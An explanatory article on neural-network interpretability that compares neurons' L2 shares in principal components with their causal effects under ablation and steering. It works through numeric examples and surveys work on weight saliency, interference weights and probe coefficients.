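# L2 Share, Causal Contribution and Merged Neuron Rankings in Neural Network Interpretability

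## What are a principal component, an L2 share and a neuron's causal effect?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what a neural network's internal numbers represent and how they produce its output. Many of its findings concern directions. A direction is a fixed pattern of activity across all the units of a layer, such as high activity in one unit, slightly raised activity in another and lower activity than usual in a third. Networks sometimes represent a topic, a grammatical role or an emotion with a direction rather than a single unit.

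A direction in a layer of 3,072 units has 3,072 entries, which is too many to interpret easily, so researchers usually report only the few units with the largest entries. A unit's L2 share measures how large its entry is relative to the rest. It is the square of that entry divided by the sum of the squares of all the entries.

These short lists help researchers name what a direction encodes, because they can look up the texts on which the listed units are most active. The lists also help with editing, because switching off five units disturbs a network less than altering a whole layer, and they suggest where to look for the computation behind the direction. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) describes ranking neurons for a concept as one of the field's basic goals, and controlling a system's biases as one of its uses.

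All of this assumes that units with large entries in a direction also have large causal effects, meaning that altering one of them changes the network's output a lot. Does a large share in a direction actually predict a large causal effect? And what is lost when a researcher merges the lists for several directions into one?

### Neurons and coordinates

Most of the recent evidence comes from transformers, the type of network behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, the residual stream. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, which works on each token separately. Both blocks compute something from the stream and add the result back to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*,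 write what the MLP adds as

W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where h is the stream vector, W₁ and W₂ are matrices of learned weights, b₁ and b₂ are learned constants, and σ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each entry by itself. A common choice of σ turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone.

The neurons are the hidden units in this formula, and their activations are the entries of σ(W₁h + b₁). For example, neuron 7 takes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through σ, multiplies the result by the seventh column of W₂, and adds the product to the stream. (Llama 3 and many other recent models use a gated version, in which a neuron's activation is the product of two such sums, with σ applied to one of them before multiplying.) The layer's activation vector contains all these activations for one token.

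The residual stream is also an activation vector, but the terminology for its entries varies. Sajjad and colleagues use "neuron" for any single output dimension of any component, so a layer of BERT base, a language model from 2018, outputs 768 neurons. "Coordinate" is a safer word for one entry of an activation vector. Each coordinate in an MLP layer is a neuron, while a coordinate in the residual stream is only an axis along which the vector has a value. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) write in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. GPT-2 small fits this ratio, with 3,072 neurons per layer and 768 stream coordinates, according to *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026). Qwen2.5-0.5B has a higher ratio, with 4,864 neurons per layer and 896 stream coordinates.

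The difference matters for L2 shares because they depend on the choice of axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, rotate every matrix that interacts with it to match, and get a network that behaves exactly as before. A direction with entries 0.8 and 0.6 on two of the stream's axes and zero on the others has shares of 0.8² = 64% and 0.6² = 36%. If the axes are rotated until the first one lies along the direction, the shares become 100% and 0%, although the network's behaviour hasn't changed. The same can't be done with MLP neurons, because σ acts on each neuron separately and a rotation would mix them before σ is applied.

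There is some evidence that this matters in practice. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that accounts for how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. The sets were about a hundred times smaller when the units were MLP neurons than when they were coordinates of the MLP's output, which is in the same space as the residual stream. They hypothesize that the element-by-element nonlinearity explains the difference.

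Trained models do not quite follow the theory, though. Anthropic's *Privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* notes that individual stream coordinates do have special significance in practice, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which normalises its updates separately for each dimension. So an L2 share measured in residual-stream coordinates may well be meaningful, even though the architecture gives no reason to expect it. A result about stream coordinates doesn't carry over to MLP neurons without further argument.

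### Principal components, loadings and shares

Principal component analysis (PCA) is one of the oldest ways of finding directions in a network. Barez and colleagues trace this use to Elman, who in 1991 applied PCA to the hidden states of a small recurrent network as it processed sentences word by word. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020), Dey, Taylor and colleagues ran PCA on an image classifier, then generated pictures for points along each direction so that a person could see what changed and name it.

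To find the principal components of a network's activations, we run the network on many inputs, record the activation vector for each, and subtract each neuron's mean so that the data are centred on zero. We then compute the covariance matrix Σ, which has each neuron's variance on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of neurons elsewhere. The variance of the activations along any unit vector u is uᵀΣu. The first principal component is the unit vector that maximizes this variance. Each later component maximizes it among the directions orthogonal to all earlier components, until there are as many components as dimensions. The components are eigenvectors of Σ, and the variance along each is its eigenvalue, λ.

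Two neurons are enough to see it work. Let neuron A have variance 17 and neuron B variance 10, with a covariance of 12. Along the direction (0.8, 0.6) the variance is

0.64 × 17 + 2 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 12 + 0.36 × 10 = 26

out of a total of 27, and no other unit direction does better. So (0.8, 0.6) is the first principal component, with 96% of the variance.

The entries 0.8 and 0.6 are the loadings of A and B. A neuron's L2 share is its squared loading, so A has a share of 64% and B has 36%. The shares add up to 100% because the component has length one (L2 is the mathematical name for ordinary length). The calculation is the same with more neurons, but the shares get smaller. If a component were spread evenly over the 3,072 neurons of a GPT-2 small layer, each neuron would have a share of about 0.03%.

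Squaring a loading removes its sign. If B's loading were −0.6, B would fall as A rises, but B's share would still be 36%. The overall sign of a component is arbitrary, since a direction and its opposite have the same variance. Researchers who need a sign have to choose it another way. For example, *Neuron-Aware Data Selection In Instruction Tuning For Large Language Models* (2026) takes the first component of a set of activation differences and flips it if it points against the average difference.

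Papers use "loading" in different ways. Some authors multiply each loading by √λ, as *On the analysis of clonogenic survival data*, a paper on radiation biology, explains. A's rescaled loading is then about 4.08 instead of 0.8, and the squares add up to 26 instead of 1, so dividing each square by λ recovers the shares. *A critical assessment of sparse PCA (research)* distinguishes loadings, which rebuild the data from the components, from weights, which compute the components from the data. The two are equal in ordinary PCA with unit-length components but generally differ in variants that force most entries to zero.

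A more serious problem is that shares depend on the scale of the neurons. If somebody doubled all of B's activations and ran PCA again, the shares would be about 28% for A and 72% for B, which would reverse the ranking. *Seven confluence principles*, a chemistry paper, explains that rescaling a variable changes the results of PCA on a covariance matrix but not on a correlation matrix, which first puts every variable on the same scale. (With two correlated neurons, the correlation version always gives 50% each.) The same paper notes that when two components have equal variance, any rotation of the pair is an equally good answer, so the shares then depend on which pair the software returns.

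A top-k list is the k neurons with the highest scores for one component. Ranking by share gives the same list as ranking by the absolute size of the loading, because squaring absolute values doesn't change their order. For the component (0.8, 0.6), the top-1 list contains only A and leaves out 36% of the component's squared length.

### Causal effects

PCA uses only the recorded activations, so A's share would still be 64% even if every weight leading out of A were zero. To learn whether A affects the output, one has to change A, run the rest of the network as usual, and compare the outputs. Barez and colleagues write the effect as the value of some output measure in the normal run minus its value in the altered run.

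That number is defined only after the experimenter has made four choices. The first is what to change, which may be one neuron or fifty, at one token or at all of them. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) switches off its chosen neurons at every token position except the first, while *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) switches off its neurons only at the last position.

A neuron's measured effect also depends on the value that replaces its activation. Ablation uses a baseline: zero ablation sets the activation to 0, and mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over a dataset. Activation patching usually uses the value that the same neuron takes on a different input. Arora and colleagues work with pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent", where the next word should be "are" in one case and "is" in the other. Suppose neuron A's activation is 5 on the plural sentence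 and 1 on the singular one, with an average of 3. On the plural sentence, zero ablation lowers the activation by 5, mean ablation by 2 and patching by 4, so the three effects on the output need not agree. Researchers disagree about which baseline to use, and the choice affects what a single ablation can show.

A claim about a neuron's effect has to specify the inputs, because the same neuron can be decisive for verb agreement but do nothing in a passage of computer code. The effect is usually an average over a dataset, so positive and negative effects on different inputs can cancel out.

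The last choice is which output to measure. Arora and colleagues subtract the logit of the wrong verb form from that of the right one, where a logit is the raw score a model gives to a candidate next token. Other measures use activity inside the network. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* ranks the neurons in each layer for an emotion, sets the top ones to zero, and measures how far the residual stream still points along that emotion's direction. Zeroing the top two to four neurons per layer causes most of the drop, and zeroing up to 128 adds little. This is good evidence that activity along the direction depends on a few neurons, but it doesn't show how much less emotional the model's text becomes.

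Changing neurons one at a time takes a lot of computation, since even GPT-2 small has 36,864 of them. Gradient attribution estimates all the effects together by multiplying the change in each activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output measure responds to a small change in that activation. If A goes from 5 to 1 and the gradient is 0.5, the estimate is a fall of 2. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses this method to select a broad set of candidate neurons before running real interventions. That order seems right, because the estimate relies on the gradient staying constant over the whole change in activation.

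A steering vector is a direction added to the activations to shift the model's behaviour. For example, adding ten units of (0.8, 0.6) raises A by 8 and B by 6. If the behaviour shifts, the direction has causal influence, but because steering changes A and B together, the test doesn't separate A's effect from B's.

In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained four small transformers, with 0.4 to 57 million parameters outside the embeddings, and studied where they represent semantic roles, i.e. who did what to whom, when and where. They ran PCA on the MLP activations, kept the components that separated the roles, took the five neurons with the largest absolute loadings from each, and pooled these into a set of up to 20 per layer. Then they ablated a role's neurons by setting their weights to zero, trained the model further on questions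 about roles, and measured its F1 score (the overlap between its answers and the correct ones) on that role.

The results are mixed. Removing the neurons for time expressions lowered the score on time questions in all four models, by 2.4 to 4.9 points. Removing the neurons for location didn't change the score on location questions in any model, but the two smaller models had scored 0% to begin with, so their scores could not fall. Removing the neurons for agents, the doers of an action, lowered the score on agent questions by 2.9 and 1.9 points in the two smaller models and raised it by 1.9 points in the third. In the largest model, it rose from 9.6% to 24.0%. Each of these figures comes from a single training run, so the exact sizes are not very reliable, although Griffiths and Musolesi report the same shift from harm towards benefit in GPT-2 and Pythia models with five runs each.

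## When does L2 share equal causal contribution?

Griffiths and Musolesi got mixed results from ablating neurons with large loadings, and noise in single training runs may explain part of this. But even with perfect measurements, squared loadings would not fully match ablation effects, because the two depend on different quantities.

### The share is a share of variance

A component's score on an input is the distance that the activations have moved along the component from their mean. If aᵢ is neuron i's activation minus its average, and vᵢ is its loading, the score is

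z = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + …

and the variance of z over the dataset is the eigenvalue λ. The covariance of neuron i with the score is the i-th entry of Σv. Since v is an eigenvector of Σ, Σv equals λv, and so

cov(aᵢ, z) = λvᵢ

The variance of z is its covariance with itself, which splits up neuron by neuron:

λ = v₁ cov(a₁, z) + v₂ cov(a₂, z) + … = λv₁² + λv₂² + …

Neuron i accounts for λvᵢ² of the score's variance, which is a fraction vᵢ² of the total. This fraction is the neuron's L2 share. The equality holds exactly for any data and any number of neurons.

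In the earlier example, neurons A and B have variances 17 and 10, a covariance of 12, and a first component (0.8, 0.6) with λ = 26. A's covariance with the score is 0.8 × 17 + 0.6 × 12 = 20.8, which equals λ times A's loading, 26 × 0.8. Multiplying by A's loading again gives 16.64, or 64% of λ. A's own variance contributes 10.88 of this, and its covariance with B contributes the other 5.76. B also receives 5.76 for the same covariance, so the identity splits joint variation evenly between the two neurons. This even split is an accounting convention, and we can't infer from it whether A drives B, B drives A, or something earlier in the network drives both.

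This 16.64 is also the part of A's variance that lies along the first component. The remaining 0.36 of A's 17 lies along the second component, (0.6, −0.8), which has a variance of 1. A researcher can therefore correctly say that A holds 64% of the first component, as long as the claim is about where the component's variance is.

### Loadings and correlations

People often read more into a top-k list. If A is at the top, they may look up the texts on which A is most active and expect the component's score to be high on them. That expectation depends on the correlation between A and the score, which is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations:

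corr(aᵢ, z) = √λ vᵢ / σᵢ

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of neuron i. For A this comes to 0.99 and for B to 0.97. B follows the score almost as closely as A does, although its share is little more than half as large.

Statisticians have warned about this gap for decades. Cadima (1992), in *Topics in descriptive Principal Component Analysis*, a doctoral thesis, argues that the usual habit of naming a component after its largest loadings can mislead, and he returned to the subject with Ian Jolliffe in a journal article of 1995. One of his examples is a set of 20 soil samples that Kendall had used to illustrate PCA, with four measurements on each sample. The second component looks like this:

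| Measurement | Loading | L2 share | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clay | 0.945 | 89% | 0.68 |
| Silt | −0.288 | 8% | −0.09 |
| Organic matter | −0.154 | 2% | −0.51 |
| Acidity | −0.002 | 0% | −0.01 |

Clay has a lower correlation with this component (0.68), which Kendall regarded as dominated by clay, than with the first component (0.74), where its share is just 9%. Organic matter, with a share of 2%, correlates much more strongly with the second component than silt does with 8%. The reason is the σᵢ in the formula. Organic matter varies so little that even a small loading corresponds to a substantial correlation.

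Ranking by correlation instead doesn't solve the problem. Cadima tried to rebuild the second component from two measurements, keeping their original loadings. The version built from clay and organic matter, which have the highest correlations with the component, correlated at 0.69 with the full component. The version built from clay and silt correlated at 0.9992. Silt matters because clay and silt tend to rise together, and the component subtracts silt to cancel the variation they share.

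Ranking by share picks the right pair in that case, but it fails on the third component. Organic matter alone correlates with that component at 0.84. Adding the measurements with the next two largest loadings, clay and acidity, lowers the correlation to 0.79, while adding clay and silt raises it to 0.99, even though silt's share is about 0.3%. Cadima advises checking any short list by computing how well its variables reproduce the full component, preferably by regression, which finds the best weights. This check seems just as sensible for neurons, and it takes little computation because it needs only the covariance matrix. However, it relies on recorded activations, so it doesn't test what happens when a neuron is changed.

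### The effect of changing a neuron

Let m be the output measure. Write gᵢ for the gradient of m with respect to neuron i, and dᵢ for the displacement, meaning the neuron's actual activation minus the value that replaces it. Then ablating neuron i changes the output measure by

m(normal run) − m(neuron i replaced) ≈ gᵢdᵢ

This is the gradient-attribution estimate from the previous section, and it is exact if m is linear in the activation.

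Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) use a more careful version in *What Drives Representation Steering?* to score each entry of a steering vector that makes a model refuse requests. They multiply the difference between the steered and unsteered activation by a gradient averaged over ten points between the two. Dividing each score by the corresponding entry of the steering vector gives the average gradient, so they can separate how far a coordinate moves from how strongly the output responds to it.

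The squared loading vᵢ² includes neither the gradient gᵢ nor the displacement dᵢ. The displacement depends on the particular input and the baseline. The gradient depends on the output measure and on everything after the neuron. For an MLP neuron, the gradient is the dot product of the neuron's column of W₂ with the gradient at the residual stream. Two neurons with the same activations but different columns therefore have identical loadings but generally different effects.

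Steering along the component makes the comparison simpler because it fixes the displacement. If d = αv, where α is the strength of the steering, neuron i contributes

αgᵢvᵢ

A neuron's contribution contains its loading vᵢ only to the first power, so matching the vᵢ² in L2 share requires another factor of vᵢ from the gradient. Every neuron gets this factor if g is parallel to v, meaning g = βv for some constant β. Each neuron then contributes αβvᵢ² and the total is αβ, so every neuron's percentage of the effect equals its L2 share.

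Here is what happens with v = (0.8, 0.6), d = v and four different gradients:

| Gradient (A, B) | Effect of A | Effect of B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.64 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| (0.1, 1.0) | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| (1, −1) | 0.80 | −0.60 | 0.20 |
| (0.6, −0.8) | 0.48 | −0.48 | 0.00 |

Only the gradient (0.8, 0.6) is parallel to the component, and with it the effects match the L2 shares of 64% and 36%. With (0.1, 1.0), the output is ten times as sensitive to B as to A, so A has 12% of the effect despite its 64% share.

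With the gradient (1, −1), percentages aren't meaningful. A raises the output by 0.8 and B lowers it by 0.6, for a total of 0.2, so A would be responsible for 400% of the effect and B for −300%. Taking absolute values first gives 57% and 43%, but those figures compare the sizes of two opposing effects and don't divide up the total of 0.2. It is better to report the signed effects. With the gradient (0.6, −0.8), the effects cancel exactly. Moving A alone raises the output by 0.48 and moving B alone lowers it by 0.48, so steering along the component, which moves both, changes nothing.

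Ranking neurons by L2 share can give the same order as ranking them by causal contribution, even when the percentages differ. When d = v, B has a larger effect than A only if its gradient is more than 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33, times as large in absolute size. For any two neurons with unequal loadings, the threshold is the ratio of the larger loading to the smaller, which is less than the ratio of their shares. For example, a neuron with a hundredth of another's share has a tenth of its loading, so it needs a gradient more than ten times as large to have the larger effect.

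Some researchers select coordinates for interventions by L2 share. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) keep the fewest coordinates whose squared entries add up to a set fraction of a refusal direction's squared length. Whether a rule like this keeps the coordinates with the largest effects depends on how much the gradients vary across coordinates.

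### What ordinary ablation adds

Having both d and g parallel to v is sufficient for the shares to equal the effects, but not necessary. A displacement of (0.64, 0.36) with a gradient of (1, 1) also gives 64% and 36%. This would be a coincidence, and there is no reason to expect it over thousands of neurons. Once steering has made d parallel to v, the shares equal the effects only if g is also parallel to v across the neurons with nonzero loadings. The gradient at neurons with zero loading makes no difference.

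Ablation doesn't make d parallel to v. On a real input, the displacement from the mean includes movement along every component. Suppose an input has a score of 5 on the first component and 1 on the second, each about one standard deviation. The displacement is then

5 × (0.8, 0.6) + 1 × (0.6, −0.8) = (4.6, 2.2)

Even with the ideal gradient g = v, the effects of A and B are 3.68 and 1.32, so A has 74% of the total rather than 64%. This case is unusually favourable because the first component accounts for 96% of the variance. If a component accounts for only 5%, most of a typical displacement lies in other directions. Zero ablation departs further from the condition because it removes each neuron's mean as well as its variation, whereas PCA subtracted the means before finding v.

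Averaging over a dataset creates a different problem, because under mean ablation each neuron's displacement averages to zero by definition. If the gradient is constant, every neuron's average effect is therefore zero, whatever its share. Researchers can avoid this by averaging the squared effects, but the square root of that average is |gᵢ|σᵢ, and σᵢ includes the neuron's variation along all components, not just v.

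There is one dataset-level quantity that does recover the shares. If m is linear and its gradient is βv, m is just the score multiplied by β, plus a constant, and the variance identity applies to it directly. Neuron i then accounts for a fraction vᵢ² of the variance of the output, and the displacements on individual inputs needn't be parallel to anything. For any other constant gradient, the fraction is

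gᵢ(Σg)ᵢ / gᵀΣg

With g = (0.1, 1.0), this gives 11% for A, close to the 12% from steering. So the condition on d isn't needed when studying output variance, but the condition on g still is.

### Patterns and filters

Work on brain imaging suggests a reason to expect that g is not parallel to v. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) distinguish activation patterns from extraction filters, two things that researchers tend to confuse. An activation pattern records how strongly each measurement channel reflects a signal. An extraction filter is the set of weights used to combine the channels to recover that signal.

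In their simplest example, channel 1 contains the signal plus a disturbance such as a heartbeat, and channel 2 contains only the disturbance. The best way to recover the signal is to subtract channel 2 from channel 1, so the filter is (1, −1). If someone computed L2 shares from this filter, each channel would get 50%. But channel 2 contains none of the signal, so the pattern is (1, 0).

The gap can be larger. In another example, two experimental conditions differ in their average on channel 1 but not on channel 2, and the noise in the two channels is correlated. The optimal classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2), which would give 80% of the L2 share to the channel with no information about the condition. That weight cancels noise in channel 1, raising the correlation with the condition from 0.83 for channel 1 alone to 0.92 for the weighted sum of both channels. Haufe and colleagues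 then simulated 64 channels where they knew the true pattern. The weights of three trained classifiers correlated with it at 0.44, 0.65 and 0.76, while patterns they computed from the same classifiers reached 0.96 to 0.99.

The pattern for a single filter w is Σw divided by the variance of the signal that the filter extracts. Haufe and colleagues note that a filter and its pattern are generally proportional only when the channels are uncorrelated. A principal component v is an exception because its pattern, Σv/λ, equals v, so its shares show where its score is reflected. Their warning does apply to the weights of a probe, a classifier trained on a network's activations. Squaring and ranking those weights can put a noise-cancelling neuron at the top.

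The later layers of a network also act as a filter, which matters for causal effects. Suppose a later layer computes channel 1 minus channel 2, so the gradient is (1, −1). Removing channel 2 would ruin the output by letting the heartbeat back in, even though channel 2 holds none of the signal. A list based on the pattern would leave out channel 2. Haufe and colleagues, who use the example of a surgeon deciding where to cut, recommend patterns over classifier weights because their classifier is the researcher's tool and the brain doesn't use its weights. A neural network does use the weights that its gradient describes. The pattern is therefore useful for finding where a signal shows up, but working out how removing a neuron affects the output requires the gradient and the displacement.

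A result on language models fits this division. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026) compares learned feature directions with the contrastive mean, which is the difference between a signal's averages with and without the feature. Directions closer to the contrastive mean were generally better at detecting the feature. But for directions learned from activation gradients, closeness to the contrastive mean had almost no relationship with how well they worked for intervention.

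### How close are gradients and components in trained networks?

Direct measurements suggest that g usually isn't close to v, though it might be if noise cancelling were the only difference between them. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) measured the angle between the main axes of variance and the prediction direction, along which the output layer picks out the model's chosen token. At the final layer, the angles were roughly 73, 81 and 82 degrees in three settings, a squared overlap of 2% to 9%. The paper's explanation is that a model has to keep its high-variance activity away from the prediction direction, or that activity would leak into the logits and blur the choice of token.

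This may be right, but near-orthogonality doesn't need a special explanation, because two random directions in a 768-dimensional space are typically within about two degrees of a right angle. The measurement does show that the angle is very far from the zero required for equality.

Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, reaches a similar conclusion and expresses it as a formula in which a direction's importance is its variance multiplied by the output's sensitivity to it. In Mistral 7B, he compared the 128 directions of highest variance with the 128 that best predict the final block's output from a block halfway through, and found an overlap of only 4%. By a common measure of overlap, two random sets of that size would score about 3% in Mistral's 4,096 dimensions, so the two sets overlapped barely more than chance. However, this test is correlational. He also added noise along each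 principal component of GPT-2 and found that the output was about equally sensitive to all 768 of them on average. If so, each component accounts for roughly 1/768 of the squared gradient, and g can't be close to parallel to any of them.

Another problem is that PCA fixes each component's direction v for the whole dataset, while the network computes a different gradient g for each input and each token. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) finds that only a small number of directions have much effect on a model's output in a given context, and that these directions vary between contexts. This is compatible with Salfati's even sensitivity, since averaging over many contexts would spread the sensitivity out. A component could then be nearly parallel to the gradient on some inputs and irrelevant on others, while its L2 share stays the same.

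*Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) reports that trained steering vectors have only 1% to 2% of their squared length in the top tenth of the principal components, where a random vector would have about 10%. This doesn't show that high-variance directions hardly affect the output, because a fixed vector can miss a direction along which the ideal shift has opposite signs on different inputs. The paper gives an example in which the first axis has high variance and the ideal shift is (3, 1) on half of the inputs and (−3, 1) on the other half. The best single steering vector is the average, (0, 1), which has nothing along the first axis, although 90% of each ideal shift's squared length lies there. For this reason, the paper keeps variance and sensitivity in separate matrices, and it notes that high variance implies neither high nor low sensitivity.

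L2 share may be more informative about causal contribution than it would be if variance and sensitivity were unrelated. *From Stories to Features* (2026) measured gain, which is how much an MLP block stretches or shrinks a movement along a given direction, for about 1,000 directions per block. Gain rose with variance, with a rank correlation between 0.74 and 0.99 among the principal components of a block's input. If later blocks preserve high-variance directions better than others, the gradient should align with the leading components more than chance would predict. But the gain of one block isn't the effect on the final output, and comparing whole components doesn't show which neurons within a component have the largest effects.

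### Changing the scale of a neuron

A final argument against treating shares as effects needs no measurements at all. Take an MLP with the common σ that sets negative numbers to zero. Double all of neuron B's incoming weights and its constant, and halve its outgoing weights. B's activation is now twice as large on every input, the next step multiplies it by half as much, and the network computes exactly the same outputs as before. (The trick also works for the gated MLPs in models such as Llama 3, if one doubles only the weights of the sum that doesn't pass through σ.)

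As the previous section showed, doubling B's activations changes the shares from 64% and 36% to about 31% and 69%, but the causal effects stay the same. With d = (0.8, 0.6) and g = (0.1, 1.0), B's displacement doubles to 1.2, its gradient halves to 0.5, and its effect is still 0.6. L2 share ranks A first in the original network and B first in the rescaled one, even though the two networks behave identically, so it can't be measuring what either neuron does to the output.

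Whether the condition for equality holds also depends on scale. Before the doubling, the gradient (0.8, 0.6) is parallel to the first component, so the network meets the condition. After the doubling, the gradient is (0.8, 0.3) and the first component is about (0.53, 0.85). These are not parallel, so the network no longer meets the condition, although its behaviour has not changed.

Standardising the neurons, i.e. dividing each by its standard deviation so that PCA works on the correlation matrix, avoids this problem but can change the list completely. If a third neuron, C, has a variance of 100 and is uncorrelated with A and B, the first component of the raw activations is C alone, with a share of 100%. After standardising, the first component is A and B with 50% each, and C's share is zero. This happens because a neuron with high variance can dominate the first component of the raw activations,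 whereas the components of the standardised activations depend only on the correlations between neurons.

Standardising also sets every σᵢ to 1, so the correlation of neuron i with the score is √λ vᵢ, as *On the analysis of clonogenic survival data* points out. Ranking neurons by share or by strength of correlation therefore gives the same order within each component. The rankings can differ across components. For example, Cadima notes that a loading near 1 in a component with a tiny eigenvalue can go with a correlation near zero.

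Standardising does not make shares causal. It divides each displacement by σᵢ and multiplies each gradient by σᵢ, so the effects are unchanged. Equality now requires gᵢσᵢ to be proportional to the new loadings, and there is no general reason for this to hold more often than the original condition. Standardising also gives a neuron that barely varies the same weight as one that varies a lot, which may be undesirable if the small variations are mostly noise.

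Networks also rescale their own activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ran PCA on 65,705 residual-stream vectors from Pythia-160M, a small open language model. The first component had 64% of the variance in the last layer's output, but 6% in the same data after the final normalisation, which rescales each token's vector and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. Unlike standardising, this changes the relative size of different tokens as well as of different coordinates. Two researchers studying the same layer of the same model could therefore calculate their shares from very different components if one used activations from just before the normalisation and the other from just after.

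## Do the largest weights and coordinates have the largest effects?

Researchers treat large network weights, probe coefficients and steering vector entries as important, just as they do large L2 shares. None of these numbers accounts for how strongly the output responds, so the objection from the previous section applies to all of them. Ranking by size could therefore fail, but experiments are needed to find out how often it does in real networks and by how much.

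### Single weights

The simplest way to shrink a trained network is to delete its smallest weights. LeCun, Denker and Solla (1990) proposed an early correction to this in *Optimal Brain Damage*. If we change one weight by a small amount δ, the loss (the error that training minimizes) changes by about

gδ + ½hδ²

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight and h is the curvature, the rate at which that gradient itself changes. At the end of training the loss is near a minimum, so g is close to zero and only the second term matters. Deleting a weight w means setting δ = −w, so the damage is about

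½hw²

which LeCun, Denker and Solla call the weight's saliency. Like an L2 share, it contains a squared size, but it multiplies this by a sensitivity. A weight of 0.9 with a curvature of 0.1 has a saliency of about 0.04, while a weight of 0.3 with a curvature of 4 has a saliency of 0.18. The smaller weight matters more than four times as much. In general, a weight three times smaller than another needs more than nine times the curvature to outrank it, so size is a decent guide when curvatures are similar and a poor one when they vary a lot.

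LeCun, Denker and Solla used saliency to remove three quarters of the parameters from a network that read handwritten digits. The saliency formula treats each deletion separately, so it misses cases where two weights cancel each other or one can replace the other.

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set a single weight in an early MLP of Llama 7B to zero. The model's average accuracy on a group of standard tasks fell from about 70% to about 35%, which is close to guessing, and the model could no longer write sensible text. When they restored that weight and instead removed the 7,000 largest other weights, some of them larger than the first, accuracy fell by only about one percentage point.

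Yu, Wang and colleagues found this weight by looking for a spike in the activations going into and out of the MLP, not by looking at the weight's size. This method works because the weight produces one enormous activation that persists through the later layers. Restoring that activation after deleting the weight recovered only part of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways.

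A large weight can also do nothing useful. Researchers at Anthropic traced such weights in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026). They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, which is small enough to write out every direct connection between its parts. For example, each input token has a direct connection through the residual stream to the logit of every possible next token. The strength of such a connection is called a virtual weight, and it is computed by multiplying several of the network's matrices.

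The vocabulary has 4,096 tokens but the stream has only 256 dimensions, so the network can't set all of these strengths independently. Making one connection useful also changes others. The researchers call a connection an interference weight if it ends up irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

In the main example, the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the model should predict "E" after the token "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any next token is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this connection changes the output, it makes the prediction worse.

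To separate such weights from useful ones, the researchers score each weight on its effectiveness, which measures how much it changes the model's output probabilities. For a connection that pushes on just one logit, their formula reduces to the average over inputs of

½p(1 − p)a²

where a is the size of the push and p is the probability that the model gives to that token. This has the same form as the saliency in *Optimal Brain Damage*, with p(1 − p) as the curvature. Suppose that one connection pushes by 3 on a token with a probability of 0.0001, and another pushes by 1 on a token with a probability of 0.3. The first scores 0.00045 and the second 0.105, over 200 times as much. The weight from "IN" to "utions" fails in this way, as other paths through the network already make "utions" very unlikely. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the most effective weights from "IN". When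 the researchers sorted by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" dropped out of the top few and "E" rose to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often.

Weight size predicts effectiveness badly here partly because effectiveness varies far more than size. The median weight from "IN" is about a third as large as the largest one, which is only about a ninefold gap after squaring, while the median effectiveness is 10,000 times smaller than the maximum. Most of that variation must come from the sensitivity, and the size of the weight contains no information about it.

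Effectiveness has no sign, so it doesn't distinguish helpful weights from harmful ones. The Transformer Circuits Thread researchers do this with helpfulness, which is how much the loss rises when they ablate a weight. Measuring it requires many tokens because the same weight usually helps on some and hurts on others. They measured it for a sample of 1,111 weights over a billion tokens. Weights with low effectiveness had almost no influence on the loss, those in the middle were a mixture of helpful and harmful, and the most effective weights were all helpful. Within each type of connection, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

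Large weights are sometimes informative. The researchers replaced the model's MLP with a set of more interpretable units, called features. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights point to Chinese punctuation and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. These weights are helpful, and sorting by effectiveness instead of by size barely changes the list.

Another feature responds to line breaks in computer code, and its largest weights suggest the wrong explanation. They come from the token's position in the text, which makes the feature look as if it is counting. But position also reaches the feature through the attention heads, and the two contributions almost exactly cancel (regressing one on the other gives a slope of −0.993). Negative weights from whitespace tokens matter more. They stop the feature from responding to spaces in places where a line break would activate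 it.

Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the lowest effectiveness raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, compared with a total loss of about 3.3. Removing weights by size did worse at every level of pruning, except for one group of negative weights. This is good evidence against using size as a general measure of importance, although it comes from a very small model. These results also don't show how often a single stored weight is useless, because a virtual weight isn't a parameter that anyone could edit separately.

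### Probe coefficients

Unlike the network's weights, a probe's coefficients belong to a separate model, which researchers fit afterwards to predict something from the activations. We saw with Haufe and colleagues' brain recordings that a classifier can give its largest coefficient to a channel that contains only noise. But that result doesn't show what happens when researchers ablate the neurons a probe picks out.

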